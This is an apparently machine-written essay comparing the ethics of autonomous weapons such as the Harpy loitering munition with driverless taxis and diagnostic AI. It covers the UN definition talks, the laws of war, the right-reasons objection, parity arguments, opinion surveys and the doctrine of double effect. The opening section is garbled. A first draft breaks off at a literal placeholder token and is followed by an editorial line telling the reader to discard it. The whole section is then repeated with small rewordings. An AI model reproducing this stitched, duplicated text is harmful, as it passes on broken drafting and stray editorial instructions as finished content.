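# How lethal targeting differs from automated driving and medicine, and which moral arguments carry over

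## What is being compared, and when does a moral argument carry over?

Software now makes decisions that can kill people on the road, in the clinic and in war. Philosophers and lawyers who write about one of these uses often borrow arguments from the others. A defender of autonomous weapons may cite driverless cars as evidence that a machine can be safer than a tired human, and a critic may reply that cars aren't built to hit people. Whether an argument carries over depends on what the machines do and how the argument works.

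### Three machines

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The passenger picks the destination and the software drives the car. It uses cameras, radar and laser sensors to detect what is around the car, predicts where each pedestrian and vehicle will be a few seconds later, and chooses a speed and a path, many times a second. A bad choice may hurt the passenger or, just as easily, a cyclist who did not choose to use the taxi.

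LumineticsCore, which American regulators authorised in 2018 under the name IDx-DR, checks for eye damage caused by diabetes. Clinic staff photograph the back of the patient's eyes, and the program either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year. No doctor has to read the pictures. Most medical programs only mark suspicious patches on a scan and leave the diagnosis to a radiologist. In both cases, the person at risk is almost always the patient, who may lose their sight if the program misses the disease or spend an afternoon on a needless appointment if it raises a false alarm.

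The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead. Soldiers launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there, picks up radar signals, compares them with a stored list of radar types, and dives onto a transmitter that matches. People decide when and where to launch it and what goes on the list, but the machine determines which radar it hits and when. It can kill the radar's crew and anyone nearby. Countries are already developing and using weapons of this general kind, as AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

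### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. US Department of Defense policy uses nearly the same words. A weapon "selects" a target when it picks out the particular thing to strike, even if people chose the category beforehand, so the Harpy qualifies. A drone whose pilot watches the video and fires the missile does not qualify, even if software flies it, and neither does a program that proposes targets to an officer who must approve each one.

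Governments have found it hard to agree on much more than this. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1980 that restricts such things as incendiary weapons, booby traps and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts spent 30 days of formal meetings on autonomous weapons, by its chair's count in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An interim draft, the GGE_PLACEHOLDER

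That draft broke off at a stray placeholder, so please discard it. The complete section follows.

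## What is being compared, and when does a moral argument carry over?

Software now makes decisions that can kill people in driving, medicine and war. Philosophers and lawyers who write about one of these uses often borrow arguments from the others. A defender of autonomous weapons may cite driverless cars as evidence that a machine can be more careful than a tired human, and a critic may reply that cars, unlike weapons, are not built to harm people. Whether an argument carries over depends on what the machines do and on how the argument works.

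### Three machines

Waymo, an Alphabet company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The passenger picks the destination, and the software drives. Many times a second, it uses cameras, radar and laser sensors to detect what is around the car, predicts where each pedestrian and vehicle will be a few seconds later, and chooses a speed and a path. A bad choice may hurt the passenger or someone who did not choose to use the taxi, such as a cyclist.

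LumineticsCore, a program that American regulators authorised in 2018 under the name IDx-DR, checks for eye damage caused by diabetes. Clinic staff photograph the back of the patient's eyes, and the program recommends either seeing a specialist or having another test in a year. No doctor has to read the pictures. Many other medical programs only mark suspicious patches on a scan, and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. In both cases, the person at risk is almost always the patient. If LumineticsCore misses the disease, the patient may lose their sight, and if it raises a false alarm, they may spend an afternoon on a needless appointment.

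The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead. Soldiers launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there, picks up radar signals, compares them with a stored list of radar types, and dives onto a transmitter that matches. People decide when and where to launch it and what goes on the list, but the machine determines which particular radar it hits and when. The strike can kill the radar's crew and anyone nearby. Countries are already developing and using weapons of this general kind, as AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

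### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. US Department of Defense policy uses nearly the same definition. "Selects" means picking out the particular thing to strike, which a weapon can do even if people chose the category of target beforehand. The Harpy therefore qualifies. A drone whose pilot watches the video and fires the missile does not, no matter how much software helps fly it. Nor does a program that proposes targets to an officer who must approve each one.

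Governments have struggled to agree on much more than this. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary weapons, booby traps and blinding lasers. A group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings on autonomous weapons between 2024 and 2026, according to its chair in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

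The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an interim draft, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A system still counted if an operator had set the target's parameters, or if it could also be used without killing, for instance to destroy equipment.

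On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a different formula by consensus. It covers weapons and components "operating together" that can find, choose and strike a target "in a way that results in loss of life", again without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argued that the new wording is looser than it appears. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The station was not part of the weapon under the old wording, because the battery can fire without the data, but it might be under the new wording because the two operate together.

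The problem grows in a network, where one sensor spots a possible target, another checks it, and the nearest launcher fires. The component doing each job can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can define in advance what "the weapon" consists of. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a legal review of new weapons. Sari suggested that the problem might force states to put equipment that is not a weapon through this review. The group's chair disagreed, telling delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one and only avoids terms that delegations might read differently.

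Sari's point also applies to the comparison with cars. A taxi is a single object with clear boundaries, but if a weapon is a changing set of sensors and launchers, there may be no single machine to compare with the taxi.

The wording of the definition remained unsettled until very late. The document list kept by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, includes new suggestions from the chair on the definition paragraph alone, dated 31 August, the first day of the final week. Austria's delegate complained afterwards, according to the United Nations transcript, that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. The simple definition is enough for most moral arguments, but someone who calls "autonomous weapons" acceptable or unacceptable may be thinking of a weapon that targets radars or one that targets people.

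### The rules of war, briefly

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as to any other. It places duties on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines", as the GGE on LAWS put it. The legal question is therefore whether people can follow the law while using an autonomous weapon.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones, and to aim only at military targets. Whether something is a military target can change within hours. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. An army may attack the bus only while it carries soldiers. A tank or a military radar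 is a target "by nature", so it is much less likely to have become a protected object by the time of the strike. The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to such targets.

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive relative to the military gain. Bombing a radar on a bare hillside when one shepherd may be nearby could be lawful, but it would very likely be unlawful if the radar were beside a crowded hospital. The rule does not require equal losses on the two sides, and the deaths of enemy soldiers do not count as part of the harm. Applying it requires judging what an objective is worth, which is a different task from recognising a radar.

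A person is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", after surrender or capture, or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless. Nobody may attack such a person unless they resume fighting or try to escape. A machine must therefore detect a change in someone's condition or conduct, perhaps within seconds, even though their uniform and rifle may look the same as before. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations against civilians and against wounded, sick or surrendering fighters. It proposed a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

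No such ban exists. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference closed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a mandate to begin drafting an instrument on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Swiss foreign ministry release in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The work is to take two years, the Swiss news agency reported in Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban, that the United States and Russia were among the opponents, and that the compromise leaves open whether any future rules will be legally binding.

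### A test for borrowed arguments

An argument carries over from one domain to another when all its premises remain true in the new one. Checking this starts with writing out the premises, including any the speaker left unsaid because they seemed obvious. Some premises may be true only because of a feature of the first domain, and those need to be checked in the second.

Take the remark "it makes fewer mistakes than a person, so use it", said of a driverless taxi. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

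1. The machine makes fewer harmful mistakes at the task than the person who would otherwise do it.
2. When the machine does the task correctly, it harms nobody.
3. If one way of doing a worthwhile task does less harm than another, and nothing else counts against it, people should choose it.
4. Nothing else counts against the machine.

The speaker states only the first premise. The second, that the system harms nobody when it works correctly, is obvious enough for taxis to leave unstated, because their purpose is to deliver passengers safely. It is also nearly true of the eye program, where a correct referral may lead to unpleasant treatment, but for the patient's own good. It is false for the Harpy, because a successful flight ends in an explosion that quite possibly kills a radar crew. The argument therefore does not carry over to the Harpy as it stands.

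The conclusion could still be true for some other reason. A defender of the weapon can repair the argument by replacing the second premise with the claim that, when the weapon works correctly, it harms only people whom the attacker may permissibly harm, or does other harm that the attack justifies. The repaired argument may be a good one, but it depends on a claim about who may be killed in war, which the argument for self-driving taxis did not need.

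Diplomats make this kind of argument. At the September meeting recorded in the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate spoke of the "big advantages" of autonomous weapons in reducing harmful effects, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. That position depends on the repaired premise, and on the first premise being true of weapons in combat. Whether a good record in automated driving is any evidence for the first premise in combat is a separate question.

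A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that is said to stop a conclusion about one from holding for the other. Many differences don't do this, and we can't list the ones that do until we know which argument is being made. For example, none of the four premises depends on the fact that the Harpy flies while the taxi drives on roads. But that difference could matter if someone defended driverless cars on the ground that a car in doubt can pull over and stop. That defence relies on a safe way of doing nothing, which an armed aircraft low on fuel above a town may not have. The GGE on LAWS draft urged states to make sure that operators can deactivate such weapons in time, or that the weapons can destroy or neutralise themselves, which would partly meet that need.

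People leave premises out of their arguments, so whoever fills them in can bias the test's result, for instance by adding a premise that obviously fails to an opponent's argument. The fair approach is to add the least demanding premise that makes the argument work. Some premises also hold only to a degree. If pedestrians accept the risk of traffic only in a weak sense, an argument that relies on their acceptance may carry over weakly, which a yes-or-no answer would not show.

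According to the parity argument, an objection to autonomous weapons applies equally to accepted civilian systems, so people must accept both or reject both. Critics usually reply that weapons differ, and they repeatedly cite four features.

One difference critics point to is that the harm is intended. The attacker launches a Harpy to destroy a radar and perhaps its crew, while a taxi company foresees some crashes but does not want them. Another is that the people a weapon hits have not agreed to the risk and do not benefit from it, unlike a patient who asks for an eye test. Critics also point to opposed interests, since the attacker may want the radar crew dead, whereas patient and clinic both want the right diagnosis. Finally, a radar crew can try to deceive the weapon by switching off its transmitter or setting up a decoy, while patients and pedestrians seldom have reason to deceive the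 machine.

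## Do the objections to autonomous weapons condemn driverless cars too?

Many objections to autonomous weapons are objections to autonomy itself. The principle that nobody should leave a life-and-death decision to a machine seems to apply to a driverless taxi as much as to a missile. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection that would hold even against a technically perfect weapon, and they hoped it would not apply to driverless cars.

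### Morality and rules

They began with what a machine would need before it could make moral decisions at all:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can write moral judgment down as rules.
2. Nobody can write it down as rules.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgment.

The claim that rules cannot capture moral judgment draws on earlier philosophers. John McDowell thought that any code of conduct, however subtle, would sooner or later give an answer that a sensible person could see was wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgment works from general principles. Suppose a weapon has a rule to attack anyone who carries ammunition to enemy troops, and a ten-year-old boy does so because a soldier told him to. A human sniper might hold fire. Programmers could add an exception for children, but the weapon would still attack an old man who carries ammunition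 because the soldiers are holding his family hostage. McDowell would expect the list of exceptions never to be complete.

The argument is weakest in claiming that somebody must write the rules down. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* traces this claim to an outdated picture of AI that leaves out machine learning. A learning system adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit a large collection of examples, and nobody has to state the principle behind them. Purves and colleagues could answer that the finished program is still a list of instructions. That is true, but it stretches "rules" to cover any computation. McDowell made the narrower claim that people cannot state morality as principles and then apply them mechanically.

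Even if the argument about rules succeeds, a machine without moral judgment might wrongly kill fewer people than a soldier would. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a later paper by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, distinguishes several kinds of mistake a soldier can make. A soldier who takes a camera for a gun makes a mistake of fact. One who knows all the facts but gives too little weight to a bystander's life makes a moral mistake. A tired soldier who judges correctly but misses and kills someone else makes a mistake of execution. Machines may well make far fewer mistakes of fact and execution, which could more than make up for poor moral judgment. The philosophers therefore needed an objection that applies even to a weapon that hits exactly the people it should.

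### The sociopathic soldier

They found it in just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight. That tradition has long required governments to go to war with the right intention. A government that fights off an invader only because it wants the invader's oilfields has a just cause but the wrong intention. Purves and colleagues extended the requirement to everyone who kills in war, and their argument runs roughly like this:

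1. Whoever decides a matter of life and death must do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain states of mind.
3. Machines do not have those states of mind.
4. So a machine that decides whom to kill never does so for the right reasons, which counts against using it however well it chooses.

Philosophers disagree about which states of mind are necessary for acting for a reason. On one common view, you act for a reason when you want something and believe the act will bring it about. On another, you must regard some fact as counting in favour of the act. Purves and colleagues held that a computer does neither. Similarly, a thermostat switches on the heating when the room is cold without wanting anyone to be warm.

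To show why this matters in war, they imagined a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. He does not treat the fact that an act would harm someone as a reason not to do it, though he is not a sadist. He likes following orders, and he spares civilians and keeps to proportionality because those are the rules. He kills large numbers of enemy soldiers without any sense that their suffering is bad. The philosophers concluded that anyone troubled by sending him to fight should be just as troubled by sending an autonomous weapon. They knew that real armies contain some sociopaths, but replied that tolerating the few who slip through recruitment is different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them.

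How much the case proves depends on why it makes readers uneasy. In the story, the man always keeps the rules, but readers may not quite believe this, since a real person like him might turn dangerous once the orders stopped. Their worry would then be about results, which the example was meant to set aside. Readers may also be troubled by a fault in the man himself, who lacks the concern for those he kills that we expect of people but not of rifles.

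Purves and colleagues put the autonomous weapon on the soldier's side of that line because it chooses whom to kill. They accepted the odd consequence that their objection would apply to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians, but not to an ordinary landmine, which kills whoever steps on it. They answered that the objection is only one consideration among several, and that sparing civilians could outweigh it. So they were not arguing for an absolute ban, and a weapon that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do might still be acceptable.

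### How the argument reaches the car

None of the argument's four steps mentions weapons. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, describe a driverless car that meets a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, too close for the brakes to help. If the car steers right, it will bounce off the parked cars and probably hit the pedestrian anyway. If it steers left, it may crash into oncoming traffic and do even more harm. Whatever the software does, it does not act out of concern for anyone. Every premise is still true in this case, so the argument applies to driverless cars too, although its inventors did not want it to.

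They replied that cars exist for peaceful purposes and to make traffic safer, so lethal choices are not part of their everyday operation. They added that a car rarely makes such choices, whereas a weapon makes them continually. If neither point held up, they were prepared to accept that the objections condemn driverless cars too. They wrote that society should set a high bar for any artificial intelligence that makes morally serious decisions, and that perhaps "no autonomous system could meet this bar".

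The fallback is consistent but hard to accept, because anyone who adopts it has to count the absence of right reasons against a driverless taxi even if the taxi kills fewer people than human drivers do. It is easier to accept if the objection can be outweighed, as Purves and colleagues allowed, because saved lives could then justify the taxi, although they could also justify the weapon.

### Both or neither

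In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) turned the difficulty into a general parity argument. He examined five objections to autonomous weapons and argued that nearly all of them count equally against civilian technology. He complained that philosophers treat a problem as grounds for a ban when it concerns a weapon, but try to solve it when it concerns a car. Unless there is a morally relevant difference, he argued, they should either welcome both or rule out both. His aim was to show that the debate is biased, not that the weapons are good.

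Some parallels between autonomous weapons and driverless cars are weaker than others. One objection to autonomous weapons is that armies that have them will start wars more readily. Dombrovszki replied that gunpowder, steam and nuclear weapons also gave one side a sudden advantage. If that reply works, it makes autonomous weapons comparable to other weapons in this respect, but it doesn't connect them with cars, because the objection isn't made against cars.

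Autonomous weapons and driverless cars are more alike in their risks of malfunction and hacking. A hacked car can kill, as Dombrovszki noted, and a network of cars linked to a city's traffic systems gives attackers many ways in. But he also argued that weapons might be safer, because they would operate only in militarised zones, where a fault would harm only combatants. That is hard to believe, because armies fight in towns, with civilians nearby.

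Dombrovszki doubted that telling soldiers from civilians was any harder than city driving. A car has to understand a police officer's hand signals and allow for drivers who break the rules and pedestrians who appear where they should not be. He admitted that this was speculation and that only experience would show whether autonomous weapons or driverless cars made people safer. Driverless taxis have since provided some of that experience, but it cannot simply be applied to combat. His remaining parallel is that a death caused by a driverless car, like one caused by an autonomous weapon, may leave a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

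Even if every objection to autonomous weapons also applied to driverless cars, it would not follow that we must accept both or reject both. An objection can apply to two things and be decisive against only one, because it may be more serious in that case or there may be less to outweigh it. A drug that causes nausea may be acceptable as a treatment for cancer but not for mild headaches. Dombrovszki came close to this point when he wrote that people accept the risks of driverless cars because of the expected benefits, and that the military benefits of autonomous weapons are similarly significant. The parity argument needs this separate claim about military benefits. Someone who thinks those benefits are smaller, or that they go to the wrong people, can consistently accept the car and reject the weapon, even if the same objection applies to both.

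Parity arguments show that an objection to autonomous weapons is incomplete if it applies equally to machines we accept. A critic who says "machines make mistakes, so ban the weapon" needs a further reason, because the same critic probably accepts lifts, which can also fail.

### Testing the two replies

Dombrovszki thought that people's hostility to autonomous weapons really came from the machines' purpose, and he tried to show that this purpose should not matter. He argued that a country fighting a just war has a right to use weapons, and that in an unjust war its attacks are illegitimate whether it uses guns, drones or autonomous systems. He added that a country may deploy the weapons for an admirable purpose, to protect civilians and bring peace sooner.

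This shows that a weapon's purpose need not be bad. Purves and colleagues can agree, since their sociopath fights on the just side. They need only claim that reasons matter more when killing is the job. Hiring practice gives this claim some support, since a police force that arms its officers has much more reason than a bus company to ask how applicants feel about violence, although a bus can also kill. Even when a weapon serves a good aim, it differs from a driverless car because it achieves that aim by killing people. It is a further question whether the difference between intended and foreseen harm matters morally in itself.

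The purpose reply is still incomplete, because the original premise was about anyone who decides a matter of life and death, and a car heading toward a pedestrian is deciding one. The car's different purpose does not make the premise false. Purves and colleagues would have to limit the premise to agents whose task is killing, and then explain why someone who kills as part of another task may do so for no reason at all.

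Dombrovszki objected that the reply about frequency includes the deaths of enemy combatants, who are legitimate targets. He argued that a fair comparison should include only accidental killings of non-combatants. By that measure, he thought weapons would still do worse than cars, but only slightly.

Suppose that in one year autonomous weapons kill 1,000 enemy soldiers lawfully and 10 civilians by mistake, while driverless cars kill 10 pedestrians in crashes where every option was dangerous. Dombrovszki would compare the 10 civilian deaths with the 10 pedestrian deaths. Purves and colleagues would count all 1,010 deaths caused by the weapons against the 10 caused by the cars, because they object to every death that a machine chose without having reasons.

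Their count is the relevant one for their argument. The example of the sociopathic soldier is meant to show that something is wrong even when he kills only lawful targets. Leaving lawful killings out of the total assumes that the example fails. Dombrovszki could defend that assumption by arguing that a legitimate target has no complaint about the killer's state of mind, but he would have to argue for this separately from his rule about counting. His count suits the question of which machine makes fewer terrible mistakes, but even for that purpose it needs correcting. Killing a surrendering soldier is wrong, although he is not a civilian. A civilian death that the attacker foresaw and that proportionality allows is not an accident, and may not be wrongful either.

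Dombrovszki also asked how many lethal decisions a machine may make before the objection applies. Purves and colleagues gave no number, but this matters less than it seems to, because a difference can be real without a sharp boundary. Deciding what to count is a more serious problem. A Harpy makes at most one attack, while a large fleet of cars may meet many unavoidable crashes, so the comparison could depend on whether we count per machine, per hour of operation or per year across a country. It also matters what counts as a lethal decision. Driving past a school at 30 kilometres an hour instead of 20 slightly raises the chance of killing a child, and driverless cars make choices like that all day.

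The two replies work better together, as an account of how strong the objection is in each case. The objection might apply to any machine that makes lethal choices but be stronger when killing is the machine's normal function. Fewer road deaths could then easily outweigh the objection to driverless cars, while the objection to autonomous weapons would remain strong. This makes the difference between the machines one of degree, which is less than Purves and colleagues had hoped for, but it is enough to answer the claim that the objection must condemn both machines or neither.

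### Better no reasons than bad ones?

The most direct challenge to the right-reasons argument concerns soldiers' motives. Soldiers also kill out of hatred, fear, revenge and boredom, and a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for these reasons either. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, argued that sending machines that can never act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to sending ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right one but may not. In Young's view, only ideal soldiers would be preferable to machines because of their reasons alone, and even then machines might be the better choice if using them saved lives.

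Even if autonomous weapons cannot act badly, whether that makes them preferable to soldiers depends on how much bad reasons matter. Suppose soldiers do nine killings in ten for the right reasons and one out of hatred. If we add up the good and the bad, the weapons are preferable only if the moral difference between killing from hatred and killing for no reason is more than nine times the difference between killing for no reason and killing for the right reasons. Someone might believe that, or might think that avoiding hateful killing takes priority over any sum, but either view needs an argument. The figure of nine in ten is also a guess about something nobody can easily measure. An awkward consequence is that, if the absence of bad motives is what counts, an army of obedient sociopaths, free of hatred and revenge, might also be preferable to ordinary troops.

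Dombrovszki attacked the requirement itself. He argued that armies make commanders responsible for what their soldiers do, so it may be enough that the commander gives the order with the right intention. On this view, the machine resembles the sociopath by design, because militaries want a machine that follows directions precisely and has no moral views of its own. Purves and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection and replied that a police officer's intentions matter morally even when the officer is carrying out official duties.

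The police example is convincing about people but less so about equipment, because a defender of autonomous weapons can say that the military officer who launches one is the person acting, for whatever reasons the officer has. Purves and colleagues would answer that the officer never decided to kill this particular person. But an artillery officer who shells a position without knowing who is in it doesn't make that decision either.

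In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Res Publica, 2024), James Simpson also concluded that the 2015 argument is unsound, meaning that it has a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. Other objections to the weapons could still succeed.

Two of the original philosophers have since changed their position. Skerker and colleagues grant that the right-reasons objection "cuts both ways", because if most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about wrong reasons would favour the machines. They now argue that what matters is the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not a soldier uses it. They base this on a martial contract, a supposed agreement by which combatants on each side give up their right not to be attacked by the other. In their view, soldiers give up that right only to beings who can grasp the value of a human life. They argue that a hateful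 soldier can grasp that value even though he fails to act on it, and a sociopath at least values his own life, whereas a machine values nothing.

The new version is less likely to apply to driverless cars, because pedestrians have not agreed to fight anyone. But it depends on the contract, and many philosophers of war reject the idea that soldiers on both sides have equal permission to kill. It could also still apply to cars. Road users accept some danger from one another, and a critic could claim that they accept it only from drivers who understand what a death means.

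### Do people accept machine decisions in cars but not in weapons?

Purves and colleagues assumed that many people feel a strong moral aversion to autonomous weapons and no similar aversion to driverless cars. Public opinion doesn't determine whether an argument is sound, but this assumption is why it seemed to be a problem if objections to autonomous weapons also applied to driverless cars. If people dislike machines making lethal decisions in any setting, an objection that applies to both is consistent with their view.

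Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018) found in six of its nine studies that people were averse to machines making morally important decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. Dinerstein's *Moral Judgments Are Better Left To Humans Not Machines* describes the medical case as an operation to correct paralysis that carried a 5% risk of death, and the military case as a drone attack that would injure or kill civilians. Two of the six studies showed that the aversion remained even when the decision turned out well. In the other three studies, Bigman and Gray looked for ways to make such decisions more acceptable.

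Bigman and Gray traced the aversion partly to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Purves and colleagues objected to weapons on roughly the same ground, and the participants applied it to driving as well. People can share this aversion and still accept driverless cars. Someone may be glad of a taxi that stays in its lane but not want it to choose between two pedestrians. But the right-reasons argument is about choices of that kind, and for those choices the supposed contrast between cars and weapons is much weaker.

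Scheutz and Malle instead asked how people judge a machine that has already made its choice. They recruited 199 people online (average age 34) and told them about a runaway train in a coal mine with four miners aboard. A repairman, or an advanced repair robot, could send the train onto a side rail, where it would hit and kill a single miner. The collision would slow the train and save the four, so the death was a means of saving them. Some participants read that the repairman or robot diverted the train, and others read that he or it did nothing. An earlier experiment by Malle and others used a similar story in which the death was a side effect. The table gives the share of participants who called the decision morally wrong.

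| Scenario | Who decides | Diverts the train | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death as a side effect (earlier experiment) | Human | 49% | 15% |
| Death as a side effect (earlier experiment) | Robot | 13% | 30% |
| Death as a means (Scheutz and Malle) | Human and robot combined | 36% | 16% |

When the death was a means of saving the others, participants judged the human and the robot alike. They also blamed them about equally, giving an average of about 42 points out of 100 for diverting the train and 22 for doing nothing. In the earlier experiment, participants were much more willing to let the robot sacrifice the one miner than to let the human do so. Neither result suggests that people find killing especially horrifying when a machine does it.

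The contrast between the two experiments is less secure. Scheutz and Malle pointed out that some participants may have read the earlier story as one about killing as a means, and that their own story emphasized the lives saved more. The order of the questions also mattered. Among people who judged the human first, 39% called the human's decision to divert the train wrong, and only 24% then said the same of the robot. The robot is also a repair robot in a mine rather than a weapon. It faces one emergency and kills an innocent man to save four others, and in that respect it is more like the car in front of the pedestrian than the Harpy.

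In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people for *Beyond Killer Robots*, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

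That autonomous system had the least support in every country. Support was lower for lethal uses than for others, and it fell furthest when a lethal system had no human supervising it. Even so, the system's average rating was below the middle of the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (Jungherr and colleagues at one point give the middle as 3.5, which would put the British average above it, but the middle of a 1-to-7 scale is 4.) The system was defensive, and an attacking weapon might well have had less support.

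The survey didn't ask about driving, so it can't be used to compare opinions of weapons and cars, but it suggests that people carry their opinions from one use of AI to another. The best predictor of support for the autonomous system was a belief that AI benefits society in general. On a common scale, the effect of that belief was 0.74, compared with −0.17 for the conviction that machines should never decide on life and death. Across all six military uses together, that conviction made almost no difference. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who see AI as risky to be less supportive, but found them slightly more supportive. One explanation they consider is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous do not want their own country to be without it.

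## Does it matter that a weapon is meant to kill and a car is not?

Purves and colleagues tried to exempt driverless cars from their objection on the grounds that weapons are meant to kill and cars are not. But anyone who puts enough cars on the road knows that some will kill people. If we can expect both machines to cause deaths, we need an argument that the difference in purpose matters morally. The best-known one rests on the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century justification of killing in self-defence.

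### Two bombers

A terror bomber attacks a residential district because he expects the deaths to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber attacks a weapons factory, knowing the explosion will also kill people in the houses next door. Suppose both kill the same number of civilians and the deaths are equally certain. Most people still think the terror bomber acts wrongly and the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly.

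The doctrine explains this by how the deaths fit into each plan. A harm is intended if it is the agent's aim or means, and merely foreseen if it is an expected side effect. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces, permits an act with a good and a bad effect only on four conditions:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least neutral.
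2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason to accept the bad effect.

The tactical bomber meets all four conditions if the factory is important enough, but the terror bomber does not, because he kills civilians in order to get a surrender. In the traditional Catholic version, no benefit can justify killing an innocent person as a means. Many secular philosophers hold only that an intended harm needs a stronger justification than a foreseen one.

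The doctrine of double effect is stricter than people often suppose. It doesn't allow a doctor to treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor wants only to relieve the pain. Michael Walzer added that people who cause harm as a side effect must try to reduce it, even if they have to take more risk themselves or give up some of the benefit. The law of war similarly requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and to warn them if circumstances allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the philosophers' factory example never mentions a warning.

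### Wanting harm and using people

Jonathan Bennett noticed that the terror bomber does not strictly need the civilians to die. He only needs them to seem dead until the war is over, and his plan would still work if they then came back to life. So their deaths, too, look like a side effect. The obvious reply is that blowing people up is so close to killing them that anyone who intends the first intends the second, but nobody has found a satisfactory account of how close the two must be. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) considers the danger that the doctrine will permit almost anything if so little counts as a means.

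Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoided the problem by looking at what the agent does with the victims. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to serve his purpose, and that involvement contributes to their harm. In indirect agency, the agent either intends no such involvement or intends one that does not contribute to the harm. The terror bomber deliberately involves civilians in an explosion, so it no longer matters whether he wants them dead or only apparently dead. The tactical bomber would be just as happy if the houses were empty. Quinn argues that direct agency is harder to justify because it involves the offensive presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes.

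Quinn's definition of a direct agent includes some people it shouldn't. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) imagined Jack, who wants to ask Mary for a date without Sam watching. Jack gets Sam to leave by lying about music at a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack fits the definition because he deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purpose and it contributed to Sam's death, but he has little in common with a terror bomber. They also noted that Quinn's account covers only violations of someone's rights. Without that limit, a commander who sends his own troops into a justified battle would count as a direct agent whenever some of them died. The limit also matters for weapons, because an enemy soldier may have lost the right not to be attacked.

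Other critics deny that intentions decide what people may do. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be strange to tell him that it depends on what he would be intending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon similarly held that an intention to harm does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, though it can reveal a fault in the agent's reasoning. Such critics can still condemn terror bombing by arguing that only a military target could justify the civilian deaths, and that a residential district is not one.

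Defenders of the doctrine can answer that an intention guides what a person does next. If the residents leave the night before, the tactical bomber flies as planned, while the terror bomber looks for an inhabited district. This difference is real, but a critic can treat it as evidence of what each bomber will do and deny that it matters beyond that.

### Whose intention counts when a machine acts?

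If Purves and colleagues are right, a Harpy, unlike a pilot, has no intentions. Anyone who applies the doctrine to a Harpy must then either find a person whose intentions count or treat the program's goal as if it were an intention.

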